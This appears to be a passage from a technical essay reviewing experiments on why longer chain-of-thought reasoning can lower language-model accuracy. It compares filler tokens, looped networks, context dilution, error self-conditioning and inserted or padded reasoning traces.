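A list of numbers that is the same for every problem contains no information about any particular problem, but its content might still affect the answer. Numerals could interfere with arithmetic, and a sequence that counts upwards could encourage the model to go on counting. If accuracy fell only when the filler was counting, the filler's content might therefore be the cause.

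For Opus 4.5, the choice of filler seems to matter little. On the competition problems, Greenblatt got 51% with counting to 300, 50% with dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum placeholder text. Dots can therefore produce the gain, but the comparison used only one length, so it doesn't show whether they also produce the later decline.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) compares 17 kinds of filler, including counting, prime numbers, digits of pi, lists of animals, and dots. With ten solved examples in the prompt, Opus 4.5 did at least as well with every filler as with none, both when multiplying four-digit numbers and when evaluating longer expressions. Counting to 100 helped most, raising accuracy from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on the expressions. Any harm from numerals interfering with this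 model's arithmetic was smaller than the gain from the extra positions.

Other models were more sensitive. Random numbers and digits of pi lowered Qwen3-235B's multiplication accuracy when the prompt contained no solved examples. With ten examples, the same fillers were among the most helpful, and some that had helped without examples did less well. A filler's effect therefore depended on the rest of the prompt as well as on the filler itself.

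Qwen3.5-397B answered 90.6% of the multiplication problems correctly without filler. With about 100 tokens of filler, its accuracy changed as follows:

| Filler | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Fibonacci numbers | +1.5 |
| Dots | +1.4 |
| Counting | −1.4 |
| Prime numbers | −10.0 |
| Random numbers | −16.0 |
| The word "pause" repeated | −78.9 |
| Names of animals | −90.6 |

The lists of animals reduced accuracy to zero. Baherwani and colleagues report that after such lists the model produced long outputs instead of short answers. The lists had changed the kind of text the model wrote rather than making it worse at multiplication in the ordinary sense. These collapses therefore do not count against step 1, which concerns the effects of computation alone.

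The evidence that accuracy declines with meaningless filler comes mainly from counting, because experimenters have rarely tested a wide range of dot counts. Lanham and colleagues' two small declines did involve dots, as did some of the tests in *Reading Between the Dots*. The amounts of filler are also modest. Baherwani and colleagues found that counting to 100 takes about 200 tokens, so counting to 3,000 probably takes several thousand, and reasoning models often write far more than that on hard problems.

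Dots are also an imperfect test of computation because they lengthen the text, which moves the answer to a later position and gives the model more places to direct its attention. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to any earlier text, including the question. Counting still raised the model's multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.7%, almost the same as without the block. The filler positions could not have been computing the answer to a question they had no access to, so something else about the longer text must have produced this gain. If filler can help for reasons other than computation, it can presumably also do harm for other reasons.

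### How a looped network adds computation

A looped network avoids this problem by adding processing while the text stays the same length. It first turns the input x into a set of vectors, called the state, and then updates the state repeatedly:

h₀ = p(x), and hₜ₊₁ = r(hₜ).

Here p prepares the input, r is the repeated group of layers, and hₜ is the state after t loops. A final group of layers turns the state into an answer. The user can choose the number of loops after training because every loop uses the same weights.

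A looped language model runs its loops before it produces each token. Going from four loops to eight roughly doubles the processing per token without adding any text. Because the model writes nothing between loops, intermediate text cannot explain a drop in accuracy from four loops to eight.

### Collapse after too many loops, and a cure

In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), Bansal, Emam and colleagues studied looped networks that solve mazes, chess puzzles and prefix sums. In a prefix-sum problem, the network receives a string of zeros and ones and must report at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. For the input 1011, the answer is 1101, where 1 means odd and 0 means even. The networks are convolutional, a type common in image processing, and they produce the whole answer at once instead of word by word.

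Researchers hoped that a network trained on small problems would solve larger ones if it looped for longer. Earlier looped networks could do this to a limited extent. For example, one trained on 9 × 9 mazes could solve 13 × 13 mazes. But with too many loops, accuracy collapsed, even on mazes the network had already solved. Bansal and colleagues use "overthinking" to mean that further iteration makes an answer worse.

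They identified two weaknesses. The network received the problem only at the start, so any damage to its state could erase part of the problem. Training also required a correct answer after a set number of loops, up to 30, so the network could learn a procedure that worked only for that number.

To fix the first, they supplied the original problem again at every loop, which they call recall, so the update became hₜ₊₁ = r(hₜ, x). To fix the second, they ran the network for a random number of loops during training, then trained it to reach the solution from the resulting state after a further random number of loops. This discouraged the network from tracking how many loops had passed and trained it to repair faulty states.

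After training on 32-bit strings, networks with neither change solved no 512-bit prefix sums, while networks with both solved 97% after about 200 loops. On 59 × 59 mazes, networks with both changes solved 97% and those with recall alone solved 83%, while networks without recall failed. The improved networks also kept their accuracy as the loops continued. On chess puzzles, the accuracy of networks that lacked one or both changes fell sharply after about 70 loops.

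The improved networks seem to settle at a fixed point, which is a state h* that the loop maps onto itself:

r(h*, x) = h*.

Once a network reaches such a state, another loop changes neither the state nor the answer. This is one way to satisfy free disposal, and it corresponds to a spoiling rate of zero in the correct-and-spoil model.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether the networks could recover a solution after losing it. After 50 loops, when a network had already solved a maze, they replaced its entire state with zeros, and it solved the maze again from the input alone. In another test, they replaced the state with one from a different maze, and the network again solved the original maze. In networks without recall, the changes between one loop and the next grew out of control.

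A network that lacks this stability can still do well if it stops at the right time. In *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied looped networks that recognise objects in degraded images. They had each network also predict how far an image had been rotated, which the experimenter always knows, and stopped at the number of loops that gave the best rotation accuracy. The method relies on accuracy rising and falling together on the two tasks.

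### Why a correct answer disappears

Bansal and colleagues' fix combined several changes, and later work suggests that these are not equally important in every network. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small looped transformers to follow a table of rules. The model starts in some state and reads a sequence of 32 inputs. For each input, the table gives an output and the next state, based on the current state. If the model knows its state after five inputs, it needs only the sixth input and the table to work out the next state.

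The models completed one position per loop, so the last answer appeared at loop 32, and training required that answer at exactly that loop. On the same problems, accuracy was 100% at loop 32, 60.8% at loop 33, and 22.3% at loop 64. Recall, which gave the models the input again at every loop, did not by itself prevent the decline.

The training requirement explains the result well, because nothing in training rewarded the models for still having the answer at loop 33. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues then changed the training to check one randomly chosen position per problem, still at loop 32. If that position is the fifth, its answer appears at loop 5 and the model has to keep it for another 27 loops until the check. Models trained this way were also 100% accurate at loop 32, but they were still 99.8% accurate at loop 64 and 96.6% accurate at loop 96.

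Varying the number of loops during training also helped. Accuracy at loop 64 averaged 30.0% when training always checked the last answer four loops after it appeared. It was 85.6% when the delay varied randomly from zero to eight loops, with the same average of four.

Bansal and colleagues' training method also adjusts the weights using only the later loops, ignoring how the earlier ones produced the state. This did not help here. Two of the three models trained this way never exceeded 60% at loop 32, and the third reached 100% but had fallen to 26.6% by loop 96. When training used the same random stopping points but also took the earlier loops into account, all three models reached 100% at loop 32 and averaged 97.9% at loop 64.

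The declining models had a sound method and computed the answers correctly before losing them. To confirm this, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues replaced the vector at the eighth position, just as its answer appeared, with the corresponding vector from a different sequence. From then on, the model followed the rules as if it had been in the other sequence's state. This happened in all 237 test pairs for each of ten models, with all 24 remaining steps correct.

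Stopping early can also reduce accuracy. In models that retained their answers well, the researchers froze each position's vector as soon as its answer was readable and let the other positions continue. Accuracy on the last answer fell from 100% to about 5%. When they waited four more loops before freezing each position, accuracy did not fall. An answer can therefore be correct and readable before the network has put it in a form that later steps can use.

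All of these experiments used small networks and an artificial task. They are useful because the experimenters knew the correct state at every step, which is rarely possible with a large language model.

### Looped language models beyond their trained depth

Looped models that write ordinary text show much milder effects. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) examined eight models with 1.3 to 3.5 billion parameters. They measured how well each loop predicted the next token of a prompt, so their results concern text prediction, not problem solving.

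The Ouro models always used four loops in training and received the prompt only at the start. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran them for six loops, the two basic versions predicted best at the third or fourth loop. In one case, the smaller version's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 58.0% over the extra loops, a slight decline compared with the collapse in the small networks.

Two other Ouro models, which had received extra training for reasoning, predicted most of the test material best at the first or second loop. They had trained with four loops, so exceeding the trained depth cannot explain why their predictions worsened after that. In the smaller model, later loops made correct first predictions wrong for 9.1% of tokens and corrected wrong ones for 7.0%. But these models are meant to write answers, so poor predictions of prompt text may matter little.

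Three other models, Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, receive the prompt again at every loop and were trained with randomly varied numbers of loops. Their accuracy rose and then levelled off. This resembles the fix that Bansal and colleagues found, but Olszowiec and colleagues ran none of the three with more loops than its training average. The accuracy of LoopUS, which receives the prompt only once, also levelled off, so receiving the prompt again is not the only way to avoid a decline.

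*Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested Huginn on 1,319 school mathematics problems with up to 64 loops, twice the average used in training. Accuracy was 26.7% with 8 loops, 38.2% with 16, 39.1% with 32 and 39.7% with 64. The last doubling made almost no difference, and accuracy did not decline. Step 1 predicts this curve. However, the number of loops varied in training, so Huginn may sometimes have been trained with more than 32.

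Extra passes may make some individual answers worse even when average accuracy does not fall. In *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, Aviss (2026) modified a 27-billion-parameter language model to make up to four passes before each token. A classifier trained on the model's internal state at the first token of an answer could predict whether the final answer would survive extra passes or, in the paper's term, "break". The modified model scored 61.1% on GPQA Diamond, 15 points above a comparable model without the change. This score is an upper limit on the accuracy a user would get, because it assumes that someone who knows the correct answers chooses the best number of passes for each question. Scoring a reasoning trace at its best moment in hindsight has the same limitation.

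### From a loop to a written trace

The accuracy of Zhou, Zhang and colleagues' models fell from 100% to 22% when only the number of loops changed, while the question, the weights and the length of the text stayed the same. Step 1 is therefore false as a general claim about computation, and a fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the words caused it.

It is fair to say that the extra loops did harm by overwriting content in the looped network's state, but this does not support the content account, which attributes the effect of reasoning to the meaning of the tokens. These loops produce no tokens. If "content" meant any information inside the network, every effect of computation would count as an effect of content, and the two views would no longer disagree.

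It is much less certain that the declines in ordinary reasoning have the same cause, because looped networks and ordinary language models can lose a correct answer in different ways. A looped network passes its full state from one loop to the next, so small distortions can build up. In an ordinary language model's trace, a written 7 remains a 7 after a thousand more tokens, although the model may stop attending to it or write something that contradicts it.

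Filler is closer to ordinary reasoning because it uses the same models in the same way, but accuracy fell differently in the two cases. On competition problems, Opus 4 lost about three points when the filler grew from 300 to 3,000 numbers, but it still scored higher than with no filler. On Gema and colleagues' counting questions, it lost 10 to 15 points through longer reasoning, and its wrong answers matched what it had written. None of the filler experiments used distractors like those in the counting questions, so we cannot tell from them whether silent processing would have produced the same errors.

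The filler results are further evidence against the version of the added-computation account in which the content of the tokens has no effect. Qwen3.5-397B lost all its accuracy when the filler was animal names but none when it was about the same amount of dots. The choice of tokens therefore matters, though this comparison doesn't show whether their meaning does.

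## Varying what the context says and how long it is, one at a time

When a model reasons for longer, its context has more tokens and more content. Experimenters can vary these separately by adding irrelevant text or by changing the content while keeping the length the same. The results bear most directly on context dilution, the reply that long reasoning lowers accuracy because the model attends less to the relevant text as other text builds up.

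### How other text takes attention away

By the softmax formula, a relevant token with score s* receives this share of a head's attention:

a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)),

where the sum runs over all the other tokens. A token with a high score adds far more to that sum than one with a low score, so it takes away far more attention.

Suppose the relevant token scores 10, an irrelevant one scores 0, and a close rival, such as a number in a sentence that gives a different answer to the same question, scores 9. The attention each token receives is proportional to the exponential of its score, which is about 22,026 for the relevant token, 8,103 for the rival and 1 for the irrelevant token. One rival therefore receives as much attention as about 8,100 irrelevant tokens.

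| Other text in the context | Share of the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 1,000 irrelevant tokens | 95.7% |
| 10,000 irrelevant tokens | 68.8% |
| 30,000 irrelevant tokens | 42.3% |
| 1,000 irrelevant tokens and 1 rival | 70.8% |
| 1,000 irrelevant tokens and 3 rivals | 46.5% |
| 1,000 irrelevant tokens and 10 rivals | 21.2% |

These scores are invented. The heads that Veličković and colleagues measured had a smaller gap between scores on average, and irrelevant text does more damage when the gap is smaller.

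The formula is compatible with two explanations of a fall in accuracy. The first is that the large number of other tokens may draw attention away from the relevant text. Any text of the same length would then do the same harm, regardless of the trace's wording. The second is that a few statements resembling the relevant text may draw attention away from it, in which case the harm depends on what those statements say.

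### Long inputs with little or nothing to read

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a longer context hurts performance even when a model can find everything it needs. They separated the information in each problem from the question with up to 30,000 tokens of other text. The problems came from school mathematics, programming and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In a fourth task, the model had to add three numbers from a list of 50.

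Du and colleagues first used essays as the added text. With 30,000 tokens in total, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B could still repeat 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. The model could still retrieve the problems, but the content of the essays could have interfered with solving them. They therefore replaced the essays with spaces, and accuracy again fell on every task.

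Finally, they hid the added tokens completely from the model's attention but kept the question at the position number it would have had if the tokens were visible. The table shows accuracy without added tokens and with 30,000 hidden ones.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0% → 47.0% | 66.0% → 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% → 66.5% | 64.5% → 49.4% |
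| MMLU | 62.8% → 41.7% | 53.8% → 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 26.9% |

The smallest loss is 7.9 points. Du and colleagues conclude that length alone does harm. Context dilution cannot explain these losses, because hidden tokens add nothing to the sum in the attention formula. They also add no computation that the answer could draw on, so the only remaining difference is the distance between the information and the question. If models do badly at distances that were rare in training, the losses support the reply about training mismatch instead.

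Distance does not fully explain the losses with visible spaces. When the researchers moved 30,000 spaces to the front, putting the information right next to the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

Three closed models mostly lost less accuracy when spaces were added. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics and no more than 3.1 on the other tasks, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school mathematics. A Claude model dropped from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU. Guessing would score 25%, so the model was probably failing to answer in the required form rather than choosing wrong answers. All of these models are now old, and the better ones already lost much less accuracy than Llama and Mistral.

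### Neutral text and conflicting statements

Liu (2026) objects in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that hiding tokens is a poor way to test the effect of length. Liu gave small open models a context containing a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and then asked for the code. The rest of the context was neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), the same text hidden from attention, or more sentences about secret codes.

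With 32,000 tokens of neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code 96% to 99% of the time when the text was visible and 48% to 54% when it was hidden. For random numbers, accuracy fell 46 points when the text was hidden and did not fall when it was visible. Liu attributes this to the long gap that hidden tokens leave in the position numbers, which a model never encounters in training. Similarly, in Du and colleagues' results, Llama lost 50 points on programming with hidden tokens but 19.4 with visible spaces. If the text were merely a distraction, hiding it should do no more harm than showing it.

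Sentences about other codes lowered accuracy far more. With 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 11% to 21% of the time. Most of the drop came from sentences that gave the same word a different code, while sentences about the codes of other words made little difference. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were right 97% to 100% of the time when no sentence gave the word a conflicting code and 25% to 52% when at least one did.

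This result is less striking than it looks. If a context gives the river's code as 4821 in one place and 7390 in another, nothing in it indicates which is right, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. The longest contexts contained about 50 conflicting sentences on average. Guessing does not fully explain the result, because a single conflict in a context of 2,048 tokens typically cut the probability of the correct code to about a quarter, whereas an even guess would cut it to half. But a model that tended to give the last code it had read could produce figures like these.

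Liu also measured attention. The eight heads that attended most to the relevant sentence gave it 51% to 77% of their attention in a short context, depending on the model, but 17% to 31% among competing sentences. The logarithm of this share accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the correct code lost, while context length accounted for 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share could fall to about 35% with almost no loss of probability. Liu did not alter attention directly, so these figures do not establish that the drop in attention caused the errors.

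These results all come from models with at most 3 billion parameters on one artificial task, and finding a sentence is much easier than reasoning about it. When Liu tried MMLU, the results were more mixed. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% with no added text, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of visible neutral text, 53.9% with the same text hidden, and 36.0% with spaces. Spaces have no content that could contradict anything, yet they lowered accuracy by 23 points, though they caused no similar drop at 2,048 tokens.

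That result partly helps defenders of the added-computation account, because it is another case in which meaningless text lowers accuracy. But neutral text of the same length did almost no harm, so the number of tokens cannot explain the drop either. The result also makes Du and colleagues' experiments with spaces harder to interpret, because spaces are evidently not neutral. Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond about 4,000 tokens, which leaves open whether 30,000 tokens would impair reasoning.

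*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested stronger models on processing many simple items at once, for example counting the positive film reviews in a list. It used only items that every model could handle individually. One experiment, with twelve models including DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 Nano, added repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky to every item. This raised the average item length from 136 tokens to 326, but the success rate for any given number of items stayed about the same.

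Success depended much more on the number of items than on length, falling gradually at first and collapsing for lists of many hundreds. Its correlation with the number of items was −0.61, while its correlation with length for a fixed number of items was never stronger than 0.12. More items also mean more work and more chances to slip, so Chen and colleagues may have found something closer to accumulated noise than to dilution. Still, their result makes it unlikely that irrelevant text alone causes large losses in models of this kind, at least on tasks like counting.

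### Correct and incorrect histories of equal length

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates length from content most clearly. It asks a model to keep a running sum. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each of 100 words, and each turn it gets one word and must add that word's number to the total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct totals are 88, 57 and −7. The model replies only with the total. The researchers score whether it updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake does not automatically make every later answer count as wrong.

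Accuracy on individual turns declined as the conversation went on, whereas in the simplest kind of compounding error every step carries the same risk. To find out why the risk grew, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, for example by changing 57 to 61, and then tested the model at turn 100. The history had the same format and essentially the same length at every error rate, so only the correctness of the totals varied.

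Even when the history was perfectly correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start. It was lower still when the history contained more errors, which the paper calls self-conditioning. The effects of length and errors also varied differently with model size. Length alone hardly affected Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, which were nearly perfect after 100 correct turns, but they still became less accurate as the share of errors rose.

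The part of the drop in accuracy that Sinha and colleagues attribute to length may not be due to length alone. A correct history of 100 turns contains 99 earlier totals in the same format as the latest one, and a model has to pick out the right one. The other totals could draw attention weight away from it, and neutral text would contain no such totals. Liu found that sentences about other words did little harm, which suggests that this effect may be weak, but that comparison covered only short contexts.

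Self-conditioning shows that more than the identity of the tokens matters. 61 is as ordinary a number as 57, and it is wrong only in relation to the dictionary and the words so far. If replacing right totals with wrong ones lowers later accuracy, the model must be sensitive to that relation or to irregularities that follow from it. This is close to what defenders of the content account mean when they say that a trace affects the answer through its content.

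Reasoning models showed little of this effect. When Qwen3 models reasoned before each reply, their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether the earlier totals were all correct or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for right answers, which may weaken its tendency to continue patterns in the context. The second is that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. Its reasoning did not refer back to its earlier answers.

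The second reason matters a great deal for long reasoning traces, because nothing deletes an earlier mistake while a model is still working. A closer analogy to such a trace is the researchers' test of Gemma 3, which kept the model's written working in the history. Gemma 3 still became less accurate as errors accumulated, even when a program had generated the working to match the wrong answers. But Gemma 3 was not trained the same way as the Qwen3 models, so the test doesn't show whether a model trained to reason would resist errors in its own unfinished trace.

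Asking models to check their earlier totals did not solve the problem. Gemma 3 improved in the early turns, but the checks used up its context and its accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models benefited little and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the checks. Showing Gemma 3 only the most recent turns worked better, but it removes errors and shortens the context at the same time, so the result doesn't show which was responsible.

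### Thoughts inserted into the reasoning

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested how models respond to bad text inside their own reasoning. They placed a passage at the start of the trace and let the model continue as if it had written the passage itself. They used four kinds of passage:

- empty remarks, such as a promise to work step by step, that contain nothing about the problem;
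- reasoning about an unrelated problem, for instance photosynthesis when the question is about a polynomial;
- reasoning about a slightly altered problem, for instance the polynomial's value at 6 when the question asks for its value at 8;
- an attempt at the right problem that contains mistakes and reaches a wrong answer.

DeepSeek models with 7 to 70 billion parameters averaged more than 70% accuracy on mathematics, science and programming questions when no passage was inserted. All four kinds of inserted passage lowered accuracy, but empty remarks lowered it less than full passages of the other three kinds. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

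The models could usually recognise the passages that lowered their accuracy. When Yang and colleagues showed them a problem with an unrelated passage and asked whether the passage addressed it, the larger models were almost always right. But when Yang and colleagues put the same passage at the start of the models' own reasoning, the models tended to continue it. The researchers read 30 of the largest model's failures from tests that inserted only the first tenth of an unrelated passage. The model continued the passage's line of reasoning in 28 of them. In 29, it rechecked its work at some point, but that work was on the wrong problem.

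A tenth of a passage was enough to cause serious losses, so the context doesn't have to be long to do harm. With these short passages, the larger models also did worse than the smaller ones, and the smallest scored about 1.3 times as high as the largest. This is hard to explain by dilution through length alone, since larger models generally handle length better. The original question was still in the prompt, but the models wrote about something else because the trace had already started on it.

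Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when the passage was a wrong attempt or a full passage about an altered problem, but the models still reached at most about half the accuracy they had when starting from scratch. The same words had less effect after the other passages, which fits the content account better than the view that any extra tokens would work. A general instruction in the prompt to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

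These passages are more extreme than anything a model is likely to write unprompted. A model asked about a polynomial will not begin with photosynthesis, and if its trace does, it may respond as if the task has changed. The wrong attempts are more realistic because they came from a smaller model working on the same problems. They show that these models often follow a mistaken line of reasoning to a wrong answer once it is in the trace, but not how often a model's own further reasoning starts such a line.

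### Rewriting and padding a finished trace

The gains-only version of the added-computation account is about benefits, not the harm that inserted passages cause. Wang and Reid tested for benefits with their padded traces. A language model rewrote the reference solutions to school mathematics problems at several lengths, averaging from 19 to 285 words. Other models then received each question with one of these versions, cut off before the final step, and had to complete the sentence "The answer is".

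Most of the gain came from the shortest version, which raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over answering directly, depending on the model. The longest version added another 2 to 33 points. The smallest gain was for a model already at 97%, and the largest was for Mistral-7B, which was at 48%. The padded version was the 19-word solution plus enough fluent but empty text to reach about 119 words. The genuine version closest to it in length had about 139 words. The table shows accuracy differences in percentage points.

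| Model | Effect of padding the short version | Genuine reasoning compared with padding |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

Every model was more accurate with genuine reasoning than with padding, and the small difference in length can hardly explain a gap of 25 points. Padding lowered accuracy slightly for three models. The declines for Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B were larger than chance would usually produce, so empty text can do some harm. But these losses were at most 2.5 points, and a hundred words is very short for a reasoning model.

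Replacing one correct step with an incorrect one did far more damage, lowering accuracy on school mathematics by 5 to 20 points while hardly changing the length. On yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge, the content of a trace with a false step was alone enough to bring accuracy down to about the level of a coin toss, 9 to 34 points below what models achieved with no reasoning.

Wang and Reid also compressed models' own traces from about 300 words to about 27 while keeping the same calculations. They detected no loss of accuracy on 300 problems. But the traces were already finished, as were those that He and colleagues altered, so this doesn't show that the models could have worked out the problems without the removed words.

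Another set of rewrites shows that text other than facts and calculations also matters. Across four models and eight problem sets, Wang and Reid compared short and long versions of a trace that, according to their checks, contained the same operations in the same order. They masked the numbers to keep the model from copying an answer. The long version was usually better by 1 to 4 points. Masking the numbers more thoroughly typically roughly tripled this advantage on the arithmetic problems. Without numbers, a short trace is little more than a row of placeholders and symbols, whereas a longer one may still describe someone buying toys and then giving some away.

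On puzzles about whether a coin still shows heads after a series of flips, the longer wording lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 20.6 points but raised Qwen3-32B's by 16.4. If both versions meant the same thing, such large differences must come from the particular words or their number. A general effect of length is unlikely, because the results for these two related models were opposite. The rewrites also differ from what the models would write themselves, so Wang and Reid put more weight on their comparison of natural traces with the same plan.

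### Traces that describe another problem

The experiments with false steps suggest that models depend on the meaning of their traces, but Valmeekam and colleagues found the opposite when they trained models on traces swapped in from other mazes. A small transformer trained without traces found a valid path in 10.0% of new mazes. Training on correct search traces raised this to 79.9%, and training on swapped traces raised it to 83.3%. The gap between correct and swapped traces was larger in cave-like mazes, where the model succeeded in 56.2% with correct traces and 89.1% with swapped ones.

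Further training that rewarded only correct paths widened the gap between accuracy and the validity of the search traces. For the model that had learned from correct traces in cave-like mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its successful answers that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. So a model does not need to describe its search correctly to find the path.

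Valmeekam and colleagues also tried swapping only some of the traces, in a smaller training set. Accuracy fell when they swapped a modest share and rose again as that share neared 100%. They conclude that consistency matters rather than correctness. This seems plausible, because if most training traces describe the right maze, a model benefits from relying on them, and the exceptions then hurt its accuracy. If none do, the model can learn to ignore their descriptions of the maze.

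The random swap removes more than the traces' meaning, so this isn't clearly a case in which a trace helps through its tokens rather than their meaning. Nothing in the training data connects a trace with the maze it accompanies. A model that learns such data well will write about some other maze, and its tokens will hold no intermediate results for the maze it has to solve. In contrast, the Catalan program that stores 24 in place of 14 still keeps the information that the next step needs, even though its numbers look wrong.

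The benefit of swapped traces must therefore have another source. It may come from the computation the model does while writing the trace, since the vectors at those positions can hold partial results, as they do with dots. Or the traces may teach the model about mazes in general, such as which cells are next to each other, better than a list of solutions does. To separate the two explanations, one could replace the trained model's trace with dots or with a trace from yet another maze. If the model still found the path, that would be a good example in favour of the added-computation account.

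These models were trained only on traces about the wrong maze, so training did not reward them for using the traces' meaning. Ordinary language models learn from mathematical solutions, most of which people write so that each step is true of the problem and leads to the next. Training on such text rewards a model for relying on each step, so a false step misleads it. Whether meaning affects the answer therefore depends on how a model was trained, and the maze results are a poor guide to what happens when Opus 4 or DeepSeek-R1 reasons in English.

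### Dilution as a rival and as a mechanism

An experimenter can test whether dilution competes with the content account in a particular case by replacing the suspect part of the context with neutral text of the same length, visible and in the same place. If accuracy stays just as low, what the original text said was not responsible, and dilution by length alone is an alternative explanation. If accuracy recovers, what the text said caused the drop. It may still have done so through attention, but then dilution is part of the content account rather than an objection to it.

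Neutral text did little harm to accuracy in most of these comparisons. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost nothing on Liu's retrieval task and less than two points on MMLU, and padding a trace lowered the accuracy of Wang and Reid's models by at most 2.5 points. Length alone could still explain small losses, losses in weaker models, and losses on traces of tens of thousands of tokens, for which there is no good comparison with visible neutral text on reasoning problems. It is a weak explanation for the 10- to 15-point loss that Gema and colleagues found in Claude Opus 4, whose longest budget was 16,384 tokens.

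The kind of errors that Opus 4 made is a further reason to doubt it. Suppose that a context contains the relevant token, with a score of 10, and one rival, with a score of 9. Among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, they receive 70.8% and 26.0% of the attention. Among 10,000, they receive 54.9% and 20.2%. Both shares shrink by the same factor, and the ratio between them stays at

exp(10) / exp(9) ≈ 2.7,

however many irrelevant tokens there are. Neutral text can therefore make both signals fainter, but as long as the scores themselves stay the same, it cannot tilt the balance towards the rival.

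With more reasoning, Opus 4's answers shifted towards sleep and stress in the grade predictions and towards 26 in the question about games. Something must have raised the share of attention going to the misleading information. More sentences about that information would do so, since each mention of the 13% adds another item to the context that competes with the relevant information. A change in the attention scores could also have done it, if the vectors the model computes late in a long trace differ from those it computes early on. Replacing only the sentences about the distractor with neutral ones would show which of these happened.

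## Repeated sampling and the reply from accumulated noise

Defenders of the added-computation account could also reply that random errors accumulate as reasoning gets longer, regardless of what the trace contains. Researchers can test this by sampling a model many times on the same question, because random errors should lead different attempts to different wrong answers.

### How small errors add up

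Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that a single mistake ruins the answer. The chance of getting all t steps right is then p^t. With p = 0.99, that is 90.4% for 10 steps and 36.6% for 100. Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to find the number of steps at which success drops to a chosen rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a success rate of 50%, H is 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 steps when p is 0.999.

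The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same from step to step and that the model never corrects a mistake. Neither assumption fits language models well. In the running-sum task, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistake had dropped below 50%. At a constant 99% accuracy, that would have taken 69 turns. Part of the growing error rate comes from self-conditioning, the effect of earlier errors in the context. The trends stayed the same when Sinha and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, so random token choices are probably not the main cause.

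Those results come from models that replied without reasoning. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 could carry out 432 steps in a single reply and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Even if they failed half the time at those lengths, Sonnet 4 would have made only about one mistake every 600 steps and GPT-5 about one every 3,000. Mistakes that rare could hardly explain why Opus 4, a model closely related to Sonnet 4, miscounts two games.

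Models also recover from many mistakes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that errors early in a trace carried through to the answer 33.5% of the time, and errors late in a trace 22.5% of the time. In the other cases, the model corrected the error or reached its answer without relying on it. If only 30% of mistakes led to a wrong answer, a model with 99% accuracy per step would be right after 100 steps 74% of the time, compared with 37% if every mistake did.

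Also, the formula describes tasks that need t steps, but the argument from falling accuracy is about reasoning longer on the same question. If ten steps are enough and the model writes 90 more, p^100 applies only if a mistake in the extra steps can spoil an answer the model already has. So the reply from noise, like the others, requires rejecting free disposal.

### Why a middling number of steps can be best

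Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, explain how accuracy on one problem could rise and then fall as a model divides the work into more steps. Their problems are sums with T additions. A model that uses N steps does T/N additions in each, so having fewer steps makes each one harder. Leaving out a constant factor, accuracy is

A(N) = [(1 − T/C) × (1 − T/(NM))]^N.

Here M measures how many additions the model can manage in one step, T/(NM) is the chance that it gets a step's answer wrong, and T/C is the chance that it writes down the wrong sub-problem. Because C is a constant, the second risk depends on the size of the whole problem and not on the size of the steps.

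For 18 additions and a model with M = 20, the table shows accuracy with a 3% risk of writing the wrong sub-problem and with no such risk.

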